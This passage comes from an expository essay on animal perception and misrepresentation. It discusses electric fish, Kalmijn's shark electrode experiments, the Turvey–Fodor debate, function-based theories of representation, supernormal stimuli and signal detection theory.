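The exception rarely misleads the fish because perfect metal spheres hardly ever turn up in African rivers. In terms of the false-alarm formula, the detector responds to nearly every look-alike, but almost none of the objects the fish meets are look-alikes. In a tank full of ball bearings, the same fish would often be wrong. It would probably not mistake them for food, though, because living things also distort the shape of the electric pulse, and one class of its receptors responds to that distortion. Warren reports that the range each related species can detect matches the range found in its own niche.

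Schwarz and von der Emde (2001) found in *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii* that, with continued training, the fish learned to compensate for these "electrosensory illusions" and stopped making errors with spheres. Some other feature of the stimulation must have distinguished the spheres, and the fish began to use it only when relying on the ratio led to wrong choices.

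South American electric fish, which evolved their electric sense independently, may be able to use the same kind of cue. *The Electric Field of a Weakly Electric Fish* reports measurements of the field around *Apteronotus*, one of these fish, and calculations of how simple objects would disturb it. The shape of the shadow depended little on an object's size or conductivity, so it could reveal the object's distance. Only a behavioural test like von der Emde's could show whether the fish uses this cue.

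### Brunswik's uncertain cues

Brunswik, a Hungarian-born psychologist who worked in Vienna and then at Berkeley, expected most cues to be much less dependable than the fish's ratio. He measured a cue by its ecological validity, meaning the correlation between the cue and the target across the situations an animal meets. A validity of 1 would be a perfect cue and 0 a useless one. (Psychologists now often use the phrase for how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, which is a different idea.)

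Brunswik thought that perceivers combine several cues because no single cue is perfect. He compared this to a lens. A distant object's size, for example, affects the size of its image, how much of the background it hides and how high it rises in the view. These effects spread out from the object like rays of light, and the perceiver brings them together in a single judgement. In this lens model, each cue has one correlation with the target (its ecological validity) and another with the judgement (how much the perceiver relies on it). Accuracy is the correlation between judgement and target.

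Later researchers turned the model into an equation. In its simplest form, which assumes that judgement and target are related only through weighted sums of the cues,

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the target, *R*ₛ is how consistently the perceiver applies a weighting, and *G* is how closely the two weightings agree in their predictions. A perceiver with *G* = 0.95 and *R*ₛ = 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.68 in a place where *R*ₑ = 0.8. The same perceiver's accuracy falls to 0.26 in a place where *R*ₑ = 0.3, even if the best weighting and the perceiver's consistency stay the same.

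*R*ₑ depends on the environment, so Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. An experiment that varies one cue at a time may create combinations of cues that never occur outside the laboratory and remove ones that always do. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular moments in her daily life and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates correlated almost perfectly with the measured sizes. Such results apply to the environment that was sampled, in this case one student's daily life.

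Gestalt psychologists had shown that people see lines that are close to each other as belonging together, and attributed this to how the brain organises what it receives. Brunswik suspected that people learn it, because lines close together are often edges of the same object. In 1953, he and Joe Kamiya measured how valid closeness is as a cue. They measured nearly 900 gaps between neighbouring parallel lines in photographs and noted whether the two lines belonged to one object. The correlation between closeness and belonging to the same object was about 0.12.

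The correlation was positive, as Brunswik had predicted, but very weak, at 0.12. If half the pairs belonged together and we guessed that the closer half did, we would be right 56% of the time instead of 50%. The photographs were also a small sample of what people see, and finding the regularity in pictures doesn't show that people acquired the habit from it.

A follower of Gibson can answer that a low correlation between a cue and its target shows only that the researcher measured the wrong cue. The electric fish supports this reply. Shadow width and peak strength are each poor guides to distance, and a researcher who measured only those would have concluded that the fish is uncertain about distance. But the reply works only when someone finds a better measure. One may not exist for every target, and where it doesn't, Brunswik's correlations are the right description.

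### Do animals use cues that can mislead them?

Even if a specifying pattern exists, an animal may not use it. In 1981, Michael Turvey and colleagues defined perception so that each property has one specifying pattern, which the animal detects. Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero argued in 2009 that evolution makes this unlikely. Natural selection works on populations whose members vary, so individuals will probably differ in the cues they use. It also keeps any cue that is good enough for survival, which may be a "non-specifying variable", a cue that usually but not always accompanies the property. They proposed that an animal's perceptual contact with its surroundings is a matter of degree.

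In some experiments, people watched two balls collide and judged which was heavier. Because momentum is conserved, the ratio of the balls' masses is the inverse of the ratio of their changes in velocity, so their motion specifies which is heavier. Many people instead use an easier cue, such as how fast each ball leaves the collision.

Suppose a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg ball head-on, and no energy is lost. The heavy ball continues at 1 metre per second and the light one leaves at 4, so the rule "the slower ball is heavier" gives the right answer. If instead the light ball moves at 3 metres per second and hits the stationary heavy one, it bounces back at 1 while the heavy ball leaves at 2, so the rule picks the wrong ball. In both collisions, the light ball's velocity changes by 4 metres per second and the heavy ball's by 2, which correctly shows that the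 heavy ball has twice the mass. A person who had only ever seen heavy balls hit stationary light ones could follow the faulty rule for years without an error.

Defenders of specification have replied that people seldom need to judge mass ratios. The change in velocity is visible only around the moment of impact, while exit speed stays in view for longer, so participants may have had too little time or too little reason to learn the better cue. They might learn it with more practice, because the specifying pattern is the only one that works every time. The defenders also dismiss other experiments, in which people judge the length of a rod by wielding it, because nobody has established what pattern of stimulation the rod produces. They also object that Withagen and Chemero argue from evolution in general when the answer depends on the task.

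The last complaint is fair, but it also counts against assuming that animals generally find the specifying pattern, because they often have little time outside the laboratory too. A dog may chase a ball its owner has only pretended to throw, although it would have seen the ball still in the owner's hand if it had watched a moment longer. Such mistakes do so little harm that selection may not remove them.

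Withagen and Chemero discuss birds that fly into windows. In their view, a clear view ahead was a good sign of a clear path until people began to make glass, and it is now less reliable. A defender of specification says that a clear view still means what it did, because glass simply doesn't reflect light in a way that specifies an obstacle. On either account, a window is a look-alike for open air that is new to the bird's niche, which is what matters for reliability.

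The idea of a niche has a related gap. Corris argues that ecological psychologists say little about an environment's structure beyond how it relates to a species' senses and abilities. If we define the niche as wherever the cue works, it is trivially true that the cue specifies its target there. Sosa's suitable conditions carried the same risk. This objection doesn't apply to the electric fish, because we can survey its rivers for metal spheres without relying on how the fish responds.

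### Constraints in the world and priors in the head

The textbook account and Gibson's both depend on regularities, such as the fact that things rest on the ground. According to Warren, Gibson's account treats these regularities as constraints, which are facts about the niche to which evolution, development and learning can tune an animal. The textbook account treats them as priors, which are beliefs about those facts that the animal must hold in its head and use to draw conclusions. Warren compares the animal to a fish, which can swim without knowing the laws of hydrodynamics.

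Bayesian theorists of perception use Bayes' rule to work out how probable a scene is, given an image. If two scenes would produce the same image equally well, but one is 99 times as common, the viewer should be 99% confident in the common one. This is compatible with Gibson's view if it only describes what an image can reveal, and specification is then the case where the probability is close to 100%. But it seems to require beliefs and inferences if it is meant to explain what happens in the brain. Some Bayesians answer that a prior may be no more than a filter or a set of connections between neurons. Warren replies that calling those connections "knowledge" is then a metaphor.

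The two views are therefore close, and some of the evidence fits both. A person looking over the false floor makes the same mistake whether she believes the floor is level or her visual system is tuned to level floors. In either case, an animal that moves out of its niche keeps its tuning but leaves behind the regularity it was tuned to.

The Bayesian account has an advantage when cues conflict. Warren and colleagues had people in virtual reality walk to a target while the display shifted the apparent direction of travel by 10°. When only the target was visible, people headed for where it appeared to be and walked in a curve. As the researchers added textured surfaces, which made the visual flow of the scene more informative, the paths straightened. A Bayesian would expect people to rely more on a cue as it becomes more informative. Warren explains the result as a strategy that copes with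 varied conditions. That explanation is compatible with Gibson's approach, but it doesn't predict how much people will rely on each cue.

Donald Hoffman and colleagues reject an assumption both sides usually share, that perception preserves at least some of the world's structure. In their interface theory, perceptions resemble the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful but look nothing like the computer's inner workings. They simulated creatures with four perceptual states and a resource that ranged from 0 to 100, of which about 50 was best and both extremes were bad. Creatures that sorted the resource by quantity lost out to creatures that sorted it by benefit, which could put "far too little" and "far too much" in the same category. Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, replies that Gibson thought animals perceive affordances, not the quantities physicists measure. Affordances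 are the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings offer, such as a gap it can fit through, and they already reflect what helps or harms the animal. If so, a perceiver like the one Gibson described should survive the simulation, though Wilson acknowledges that Hoffman's group had not tested that case.

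## Whether responding to a look-alike is a mistake

If animals perceive affordances, as Gibson thought, a shark that digs up a pair of electrodes seems to have perceived a meal where there was none. In 1981, Gibson's followers Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace argued that such a shark makes no mistake. Their critics thought the shark was obviously mistaken. Both sides accept the same experiments, so their disagreement is only partly about what sharks do.

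### Kalmijn's electrodes

In *The Electric Sense of Sharks and Rays*, Kalmijn (1971) tested whether sharks and rays use their electric sense to find food. He kept 15 small-spotted catsharks and three thornback rays in plastic wading pools with sand on the bottom. The pools contained no metal, because metal generates electric currents in sea water.

The prey was plaice, a flatfish that hides under sand. A hungry shark that passed within about 15 cm of a buried plaice turned sharply towards it, sucked up the sand, blew it out through its gill slits and seized the fish. The shark could have been using sight, smell, water movements or the plaice's electric field. To find out which, Kalmijn enclosed the plaice in a chamber made of agar, a seaweed jelly. The agar hid the fish and blocked most of its smell and movement, but let the electric field through. He usually roused the sharks first by adding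 a few drops of whiting juice to the water.

| What lay under the sand | Half-hour runs | What the sharks and rays did |
|---|---|---|
| Plaice in the agar chamber | 6 | Dug above the fish |
| Empty agar chamber | 3 | Did not respond |
| Pieces of whiting in the chamber | 2 | Searched at the chamber's water outlet |
| Plaice in the chamber, under plastic film | 2 | Did not respond |
| Electrodes carrying 4 microamperes | 6 | Dug up the electrodes |
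| Electrodes without current | 3 | Did not respond |

The film was a hundredth of a millimetre thick, so it could hardly have muffled the plaice's movements much more than the agar roof already did. But it blocked electric current, and the animals passed close to the plaice without noticing it.

Kalmijn counted a run as positive only if its five or six animals made at least 20 well-aimed responses in total, and as negative only if they made no definite response. Hopkins, in *A Biological Function for Electroreception in Sharks and Rays*, admires Kalmijn's paper for making its case without tables or statistics. Because the paper has none, we can't calculate how often a shark that passed the electrodes attacked them.

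Kalmijn's imitation of a plaice's electric field was crude. The real field has a steady part and a fluctuating part, and he imitated only one at a time, with a direct current in three runs and a current that alternated once a second in the other three. Either was enough to draw a response. In another test he laid a piece of whiting on the sand, 5 cm from each electrode. Its smell excited the animals, but they often swam over the food to dig at the electrodes, and often left without finding it.

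Wild sharks also attack electrodes. Dawson, Heyer and colleagues (1980), in *Field Experiments on Electrically Evoked Feeding Responses in the Dogfish Shark*, sank a panel into the seabed off Cape Cod and attracted dogfish sharks with liquefied herring released from its middle. Two electrodes 2 cm apart on one side of the panel imitated a small fish, and two electrodes 5 cm apart on the other side imitated a larger one. Of 112 responses by larger sharks, 44 were attacks on the wide pair that began at least 30 cm away. When both pairs were on, small sharks that had attacked the narrow pair often veered away from the wide one. The electrodes were the only foreign part of the sharks' home environment.

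### The argument that the shark makes no error

Turvey and colleagues reason as follows:

1. In the shark's niche, a law connects edible things with electric fields of a certain type, F. Such a field occurs there only when something edible is present.
2. Because of this law, "the shark detects a field of type F" and "the shark takes something to be edible" are two descriptions of one state of affairs, which involves both the shark and its niche. The shark does not infer one from the other.
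3. The electrodes produce a field of type F, and the shark detects it.
4. The source therefore appears edible, which is how anything with such a field ought to appear to a shark.
5. Digging there is the right action for a hungry shark in its niche, and ignoring the field would be the wrong one.
6. The shark therefore makes no error in either perceiving or acting.

They compare the shark to a person looking at a straight stick half under water. The stick looks bent because light changes direction as it leaves the water, and they ask how else a straight stick should look there. They think scientists should explain the appearance by physics, without supposing that the viewer has drawn a faulty conclusion.

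If nearly every such field comes from a fish, the shark was right to dig, since a shark that ignored these fields would go hungry. But a sensible action can rest on something false. Someone who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecaster predicts rain acts sensibly even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. To show that the shark also made no perceptual error, Turvey and colleagues need step 2, which allows no difference between detecting the field and taking something to be edible.

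Turvey and colleagues use a wasp and a vine to argue that responding to a look-alike need not be a mistake. *Trichogramma*, a tiny parasitic wasp, lays its eggs inside the eggs of other insects. It accepts objects that are motionless, exposed, large enough for its body and possible to walk on. Mercury globules, glass rods, lobelia seeds and grains of sand fit this description as well as insect eggs do, and the wasp tries in vain to pierce them with its egg-laying tube. Seedlings of the vine *Monstera gigantea* need a tree to climb, so they grow towards the darkest part of the horizon, which is usually the nearest tree. If a dark box with one open side is placed nearby, a seedling grows into it and loses the light it needs. Turvey and colleagues hold that the seedling would have acted wrongly only if it had not grown towards the dark.

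The wasp is a weak example. Mercury globules and glass rods are rare outdoors, but seeds and sand grains are not. If the wasp often meets suitable grains where it searches, the supposed law that only eggs have the features it responds to fails even in its niche. Kalmijn's rays raise a similar doubt, because a plaice's field did not always come from a fish the ray could eat. When a ray caught a plaice that was too big to swallow, it spat the fish out alive.

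### What counts as perceiving

Turvey and colleagues define perceiving strictly. A shark can perceive that something is edible only if there is a law in its niche by which some pattern of energy specifies edible things. An edible thing must also be present, the pattern it produces must be available to the shark, and the shark must detect that pattern.

| What fails | How Turvey and colleagues would describe the result | Example |
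|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The animal perceives something edible | A shark finds a buried plaice |
| No edible thing is present | Something else appears edible | A shark digs up electrodes |
| The pattern is not available | A lack of perceiving | Plastic film covers the plaice |
| The animal does not detect the pattern | A lack of perceiving | A shark with cut sensory nerves passes a plaice |
| There is no such law in the niche | The animal infers or judges | A wasp finds an egg where suitable sand grains are common |

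None of these results counts as a perceptual error. Turvey and colleagues say that perceiving is a property of the animal and its environment together, and that a property can be present or absent but not right or wrong.

The word "perceive" then works like the word "find". Nobody can falsely find keys, because the keys have to be there, but a person can wrongly think she has found them. The definition likewise rules out false perceiving but not false appearances, since the electrodes appear edible and are not. The table's last row is awkward for a theory meant to do without inference, because it implies that the wasp reasons about eggs if its habitat contains too much sand.

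The definition is also imprecise. The pattern in its second condition is the one that results from the edible thing's presence, so strictly there is no such pattern when that thing is absent. Yet Turvey and colleagues say that the other conditions still hold at the electrodes. They must mean a pattern of the same type with a different cause, but then a shark can detect the pattern when there is no fish.

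### Law or correlation

Turvey and colleagues were replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had criticised Gibson in the same journal that year. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the senses detect properties of the stimulus, such as patterns in light, and that a perceiver must infer from these what is in the world. They thought the patterns are correlated with things in the world, but that a perceiver can benefit from the correlation only by using it in some way. In their view, misperception is the false conclusion a perceiver infers when the correlation fails.

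They also objected that Gibson's account explains too much unless he limits the properties that a perceiver can "pick up". Otherwise, we could say that someone recognises a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe, which explains nothing.

On their view, the shark's receptors detect a field and the shark infers a fish. Kalmijn's experiments fit the first part well. The attacks stopped when he blocked the field but left the fish, and resumed when he supplied the field without a fish. But the experiments don't show that the shark makes anything like an inference before it digs, because it would have done the same if its receptors simply triggered a search.

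Turvey and colleagues replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had mistaken a law for a correlation. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If diamonds were the only things anyone mined from kimberlite, a volcanic rock, it would also be true that everything mined from kimberlite has that index. But this statement would not be a law, because its truth would depend on what miners happened to dig up.

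The shark's "law" seems closer to the statement about kimberlite. The chemistry of a living plaice guarantees that it has an electric field, but the shark relies on the reverse, that such a field comes from a plaice. Physics doesn't guarantee this, and it holds only as long as the sea contains few other sources of similar fields.

Turvey and colleagues answer that every law applies only where the right conditions exist. The laws of electron orbits, for example, are still laws even though they don't operate in the core of the sun, where atoms have lost their electrons. But if the niche sets the limits of the shark's law, we have to decide whether electrodes off Cape Cod are inside the wild dogfish's niche. The law is false if they are inside it, and true by definition if we count them as outside merely because they fool the shark. The second option has the same circularity that threatened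 Sosa's suitable conditions.

### Why does the shark stop digging?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa thought that step 2 could not explain why the shark eventually gives up. In a blog post, *TSRM's Shark Example 1* (2010), named after the initials of Turvey and his co-authors, he suggested that the shark first believes, falsely, that there is something edible in the sand, and stops when digging changes its mind. But if detecting the field is the same as taking its source to be edible, the shark must take the source to be edible for as long as it detects the field. When digging reveals nothing to eat, the shark then takes the source to be both edible and inedible, and Aizawa asked why that should make it stop.

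A reader who defended ecological psychology answered Aizawa in the comments, arguing that digging gives the shark more information, perhaps through sight or smell, and that an animal has limited energy to spend on an unsuccessful search. The reader also argued that calling the shark mistaken is odd, because only the experimenter knows about the trick. Aizawa replied that a belief formed in a normally reliable way can still be false, whether or not the believer can tell.

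Aizawa seems right that an animal can be in error without noticing it. A person who carries a forged banknote is wrong about its value even if she never finds out. His argument from giving up is less secure, because Kalmijn's sharks also stopped digging when there *was* a fish. They could not reach the plaice inside the agar chamber, and they moved away after some vigorous attempts. Presumably they had not concluded that nothing edible was there. They may simply have stopped trying to reach the fish, and a shark at the electrodes may do the same, so giving up is poor evidence that the shark no longer believes a fish is there.

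Aizawa raised another objection in *TSRM's Shark Example 6* (2010). Sharks also search for food by smell, as they did at the outlet of the chamber that held whiting. Detecting the field and detecting the smell are plainly different, so they can't both be the same thing as taking something to be edible.

A defender could answer that "is" sometimes means "is one way of", as in "being in Paris is being in France". Detecting the field and detecting the smell would then be two ways of taking something to be edible, just as being in Paris and being in Lyon are two ways of being in France. This answers the objection about smell but not the one about giving up, because a shark that still detects the field would still take the source to be edible.

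### The plastic tomato

Greif (2019), in *Affording Illusions?*, distinguishes two kinds of mistake, misperception and visual illusion. Someone who takes a red, round plastic replica for a tomato misperceives it but has no visual illusion, because the replica really is red and round. Someone who sees an ordinary tomato as purple and cubic has an illusion, or a hallucination if the fault lies in their own senses.

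The shark is like the person with the plastic tomato. It locates a real electric field accurately enough to uncover the electrodes, but it gets the affordance wrong, because the source isn't food. The electric fish that misjudges its distance from a metal sphere, by contrast, has an illusion, because it gets a property of the object wrong, but it probably doesn't mistake the sphere for food.

Turvey and colleagues hold that information exists only where the affordance is real. Greif largely agrees, but he allows that an animal can misperceive an affordance. His way of speaking seems more useful, because it lets us accept the persuasive part of step 3, that the shark detects the field correctly, and still say that something has gone wrong.

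### Measuring error against a function

An instrument can be wrong without inferring anything. A simple aircraft altimeter contains a sealed capsule that expands as air pressure falls and moves a needle along a scale of heights. If the weather lowers the pressure by 10 hectopascals while the aircraft stands on the runway, the indicated height rises by about 80 metres. The capsule has responded correctly to the pressure, but the indicated height is wrong. So even if Turvey and colleagues are right that the shark makes no inference, it could still be making an error.

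One could reply that the altimeter is wrong only because its makers marked the dial in heights, whereas nobody decided that the shark's response should mean "fish". Many philosophers look to biological function for a standard that does not depend on a maker. Roughly, a mechanism's function is what it did in the past that explains why natural selection kept it.

A frog illustrates the reason for turning to functions. Certain cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving objects, so it snaps at flies and also at pellets that an experimenter moves past it. If the frog's internal state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or pellet", and the frog is right every time. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, the shark's state would represent "fish or electrodes", and no detector could ever be mistaken.

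Functions may explain how responding to a look-alike can be a mistake, because a mechanism can fail to do what it is for. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, describes a common version of this theory. One mechanism has the function of producing an internal state when some condition holds, and another uses that state to produce a response that normally succeeds only because the condition holds. The state represents the condition, and it misrepresents when it occurs without the condition. Artiga gives the example of a nerve cell that makes a cricket steer away from bats when the cricket hears ultrasound. If the cell fires when there is no bat, it misrepresents.

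Artiga also argues that we need misrepresentation to explain failed behaviour. For example, clothes moths fly into traps baited with the scent of females, although no female is there. There could be more traps than females, so the scent may not be better correlated with females than with traps. Artiga explains the flight by an internal state that represents a willing mate because of its evolutionary history, regardless of what the scent now accompanies. He adds that a state can be false even if the animal cannot detect its own mistakes, which supports Aizawa's answer to the reader who said that only the experimenter knew about the trick.

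#### Dretske's bacterium

Dretske saw in the 1980s that an appeal to function may not be enough to settle whether such a response is a mistake. Some bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, that field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that follow it north swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. A bar magnet held over the water can lead the bacteria up into the oxygen-rich water, which kills them.

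If the function of the bacterium's magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent its location when the bar magnet is near. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicate it correctly, but the field no longer leads to safety. Both descriptions of their function fit the bacterium's history, and its behaviour doesn't favour either.

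According to Greif, Dretske addressed this problem by considering organisms that receive information about the same thing through several independent channels. Suppose a smell, a sound and an electric field can each produce the same state in an animal, and all three normally come from prey. The state then more plausibly represents prey than any one of the cues. One could still insist that it represents "this smell, that sound or that field". Dretske answered that an animal that learns can keep adding cues, so no fixed list of them could be what the state represents.

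A shark detects food through several channels, but it is unclear whether they all lead to one internal state. In Kalmijn's pools, smell started an excited search, the electric field directed the strike, and touch made the shark bite, though it bit pebbles too. Each cue might control its own step without contributing to a common state that represents food. If so, the shark is in much the same position as the bacterium when it strikes, and Dretske's proposal doesn't clearly settle whether striking at the electrodes is a mistake.

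#### Millikan against Neander

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both explain what a state represents by biological function, but they disagree about the frog. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. The frog's snapping and digestion fulfil their functions only if the object is food, so the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it. Neander looks instead at the part of the frog's visual system that produces the state. Its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents something small, dark and moving, and it is accurate when the object is a pellet.

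Fodor objected to both Millikan's and Neander's accounts that natural selection can't favor snapping at food over snapping at small, dark, moving things, or the reverse. If every small, dark, moving thing that ancestral frogs met was food, the frogs that snapped at such things were the same frogs that snapped at food, with the same number of offspring. But the two descriptions refer to different links in a causal chain. Ancestral frogs snapped at flies because the flies were small, dark and moving, and they benefited because the flies were nutritious. Selection depended on both links, and Millikan and Neander disagree about which one determines what the frog's internal state represents.

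The shark's history has the same two links. Its ancestors dug where they detected certain fields, and they benefited because fish were there. On Millikan's account, the shark's state represents prey, so it is false at the electrodes. Neander's account is most naturally read as saying that the state represents a certain kind of field, so it is true at the electrodes. On that reading, Neander would agree with Turvey and colleagues that the shark's sense has not erred, though they would reject her talk of representation.

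Millikan's account explains why something has gone wrong for the shark, but it leaves unclear exactly what the state represents. The ray that spat out a large plaice was right if its state represented "fish" and wrong if it represented "fish I can swallow". Neander's account stays close to what physiologists can measure, but it makes error rare. The shark's state would still be false on her account if an experimenter stimulated the nerves from its receptors when there was no field in the water.

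### What observation could decide

Some of these disagreements are about facts that biologists could check. A survey of the seabed could show how often something other than prey produces a field that sharks attack, and so whether anything like the law in step 1 holds. Biologists would first need to know which fields sharks attack, since not every electric source attracts them. Kalmijn recounts that a blindfolded shark fled from a rusty steel wire several centimetres from its head. He also recounts that catfish nibbled at electrodes carrying slightly less than one microampere but avoided stronger currents.

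Another experiment could test what a shark learns from failure by burying electrodes in one place and an unreachable plaice in another, letting the shark dig at both, and seeing whether it later returns to one more often. If it did, it would have used some further cue to tell the fish from the electrodes. Kalmijn's animals kept responding to plaice in agar and to electrodes for at least eight months, without an appreciable decline. This suggests that they didn't learn to ignore such sources, unlike the electric fish that learned to correct for metal spheres. But the comparison isn't fair, because he gave them bits of whiting elsewhere in the pool to keep them from losing interest.

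Researchers could test Dretske's proposal by looking for nerve cells in the shark's brain that respond to prey whether the shark detects it by smell or by its electric field. Finding such cells would strengthen the case that the shark's response represents prey, and so misrepresents the electrodes as prey.

No experiment of this kind would settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, because they can agree on every fact about what the shark detects, what it does and how its ancestors benefited. Nor would an experiment settle whether to say that the shark "misperceives" the electrodes or that they "appear edible" to it. If a shark digs 100 times and finds fish 90 times and electrodes 10 times, its predictive value is 90% when we count prey as the target and 100% when we count electric fields, but it eats the same number of fish in both cases.

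The choice of target still matters in practice. Suppose an aquarium keeper notices a shark repeatedly digging at a buried fitting that leaks a weak current. If she wants to know whether the shark is ill, she should check whether it responds normally to electric fields, and by that standard nothing is wrong with it. But if she wants to know whether it will feed itself, she should treat prey as the target and count each dig at the fitting as a false alarm.

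## Animals that respond to dummies and to altered surroundings

If the aquarium keeper knew exactly which feature of an electric field her shark responds to, she could predict which other fittings it will dig at. Biologists look for such features with dummies, objects that have some of a target's features but lack others. Kalmijn's electrodes reproduced part of a plaice's electric field and nothing else of the fish. When an animal treats a dummy as it would treat the target, their shared features must be enough to cause the response.

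Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, used the term "sign stimulus" for a feature that is enough to trigger a response. A male stickleback, a small fish that turns red underneath in the breeding season, will attack a wooden float that drifts into his territory if it has a red underside, even if it has no fins or eyes. Here the red underside is a cue and the float is a look-alike. Tinbergen and Lorenz thought each such response had its own "innate releasing mechanism". Biologists seldom use that idea now, but they still accept that a simple feature can trigger a complicated response.

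### Gull chicks and the red patch

Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on the lower half of their parent's yellow bill. In the 1940s Tinbergen showed chicks models and counted their pecks to find out whether the presence, colour and position of the patch mattered. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in the data he published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

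Tinbergen later blamed his procedure. He had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to allow for that. The imbalance could have lowered red's average. In an invented example, chicks peck 10 times at a red patch when they first see it and 9 times at a black one, and peck once less at each later showing of the same model. If the experimenter shows red six times and black twice, red averages 7.5 pecks and black 8.5. If he shows each twice, red averages 9.5 and black still averages 8.5.

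Ten Cate and colleagues showed chicks replicas of the original models on Tinbergen's unequal schedule. Red again did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in the red-patched model declined disproportionately. When the researchers showed every model equally often, the chicks preferred red, and the ranking of the other models didn't change.

The preference for red has held up, but the usual description of how Tinbergen found it is wrong, because he never ran the balanced experiment that he later described. In ten Cate's history of the study, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces on a blog, ten Cate concludes that later publications became more and more detached from the original data, and links the changes partly to "expectancy biases", the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. Tinbergen's adjusted figures turned out to be roughly right, but they were weak evidence at the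 time because he chose the correction after seeing a result he didn't expect.

In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Jack Hailman used models to study a related species and concluded that the bill was the main part of the stimulus. A cock's head did not score significantly below his standard model, so the rest of the head seems to matter little. He then varied the bill alone, making it more pointed, rounder, very short, or extremely long and thin.

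### A toad's rule for worms

A cue can also be a relation between two features. From the late 1960s, the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied how common toads recognise prey. He put a toad in a glass container, moved a small strip of dark card around it, and counted how often the toad turned towards the strip. When the strip moved lengthwise, as a worm crawls, the toad treated it as prey and turned more often towards longer strips, up to a point. When the same strip moved crosswise, the toad mostly ignored it, and making the strip longer reduced the response further.

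The strip had the same area, colour and speed in both conditions, so none of these can explain the difference. The strip's orientation can't explain it either, because the toad treats an upright strip as prey when it moves up or down but not when it moves sideways. The toad must respond to the strip's shape relative to the direction in which the strip moves.

This cue probably works well where toads live, because worms, millipedes and slugs travel lengthwise, while a grass stem in the wind sways across its length. Ewert also found nerve cells in the toad's midbrain that responded more to lengthwise strips than to crosswise ones. Toads with damage to a neighbouring part of the brain snapped at both, and at large objects that a healthy toad would avoid. This suggests that signals in a healthy toad suppress a more general tendency to snap at moving things.

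### Responses that peak beyond the natural range

Some dummies, which biologists call supernormal stimuli, cause a stronger response than the real target. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate model of a parent's head. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black spots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

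Natural selection can only correct responses to things that animals meet, so evolution can produce a preference for something that doesn't exist. As a hypothetical example, a bird retrieves eggs that roll out of its nest and has to tell them from pebbles. Its eggs average 6 cm in length and the pebbles 5 cm, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The last column shows how many times as common each length is among eggs as among pebbles.

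| Length | Share of eggs at least this long | Eggs relative to pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 cm | 84% | 1 |
| 6 cm | 50% | 7 |
| 7 cm | 2% | 403 |
| 8 cm | 0.003% | 22,026 |

Within the range of lengths a bird is likely to meet, the longer an object is, the more likely it is to be an egg. A bird whose response grows stronger with length will therefore do well, and it will respond more strongly to an 8 cm dummy than to its own average egg. A second bird that preferred 7 cm eggs and lost interest in longer ones would do just as well, because hardly any of its eggs would be longer than that. Selection would therefore not favor either bird over the other unless someone put a large dummy beside the nest.

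Training can have the same effect within one animal's lifetime. In 1959, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with greenish light of 550 nanometres, but not when the light was slightly yellower. Afterwards they pecked most at light of about 540 nanometres, a shift away from the unrewarded colour that psychologists call peak shift. Pigeons trained with the rewarded colour alone pecked most at that colour, so the shift came from learning not to peck at the yellower light.

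Exaggeration may not explain every supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the banded rod matched a newly hatched chick's view of its parent's bill as it crouches in the nest. Later experiments gave little support to that idea, but found some evidence that chicks choose food that is red, thin or striped. If so, chicks may peck the rod more because it resembles food as well as a bill.

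### When a look-alike is worth tolerating

A detector that responds to dummies can persist for generations because dummies are rare and its mistakes usually do little harm. We can state this precisely with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. As before, *p* is the share of targets. Let *x* be the value of the cue, such as an object's length, and let *T*(*x*) and *N*(*x*) be how common that value is among targets and non-targets, respectively. Compared with ignoring the object, the animal gains *B* by responding to a target and loses *C* by responding to a non-target.

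1. Targets with the value *x* make up *pT*(*x*) of everything the animal meets, and non-targets with that value make up (1 − *p*)*N*(*x*).
2. If the animal responds whenever it meets *x*, it gains *B* × *pT*(*x*) on average and loses *C* × (1 − *p*)*N*(*x*).
3. Responding pays when the gain is larger than the loss.
4. Dividing both sides by *BpN*(*x*) gives the rule: respond when

*T*(*x*)/*N*(*x*) > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*C*/*B*].

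The left side is the likelihood ratio, shown in the last column of the egg table. The right side is the odds against a target multiplied by the relative cost of a false alarm. Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, starts from a fuller formula with separate payoffs for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. That formula gives the same rule if *B* is the payoff of a hit minus that of a miss, and *C* is the payoff of a correct rejection minus that of a false alarm.

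Suppose a bird gains 1 unit of energy from each edible caterpillar it eats and loses 10 units from each one of a poisonous kind that looks identical. Appearance doesn't help the bird tell them apart, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The bird could instead inspect each caterpillar closely, which always reveals the poisonous kind but takes 0.2 units of time and effort per caterpillar. The table shows the bird's net gain from 100 caterpillars.

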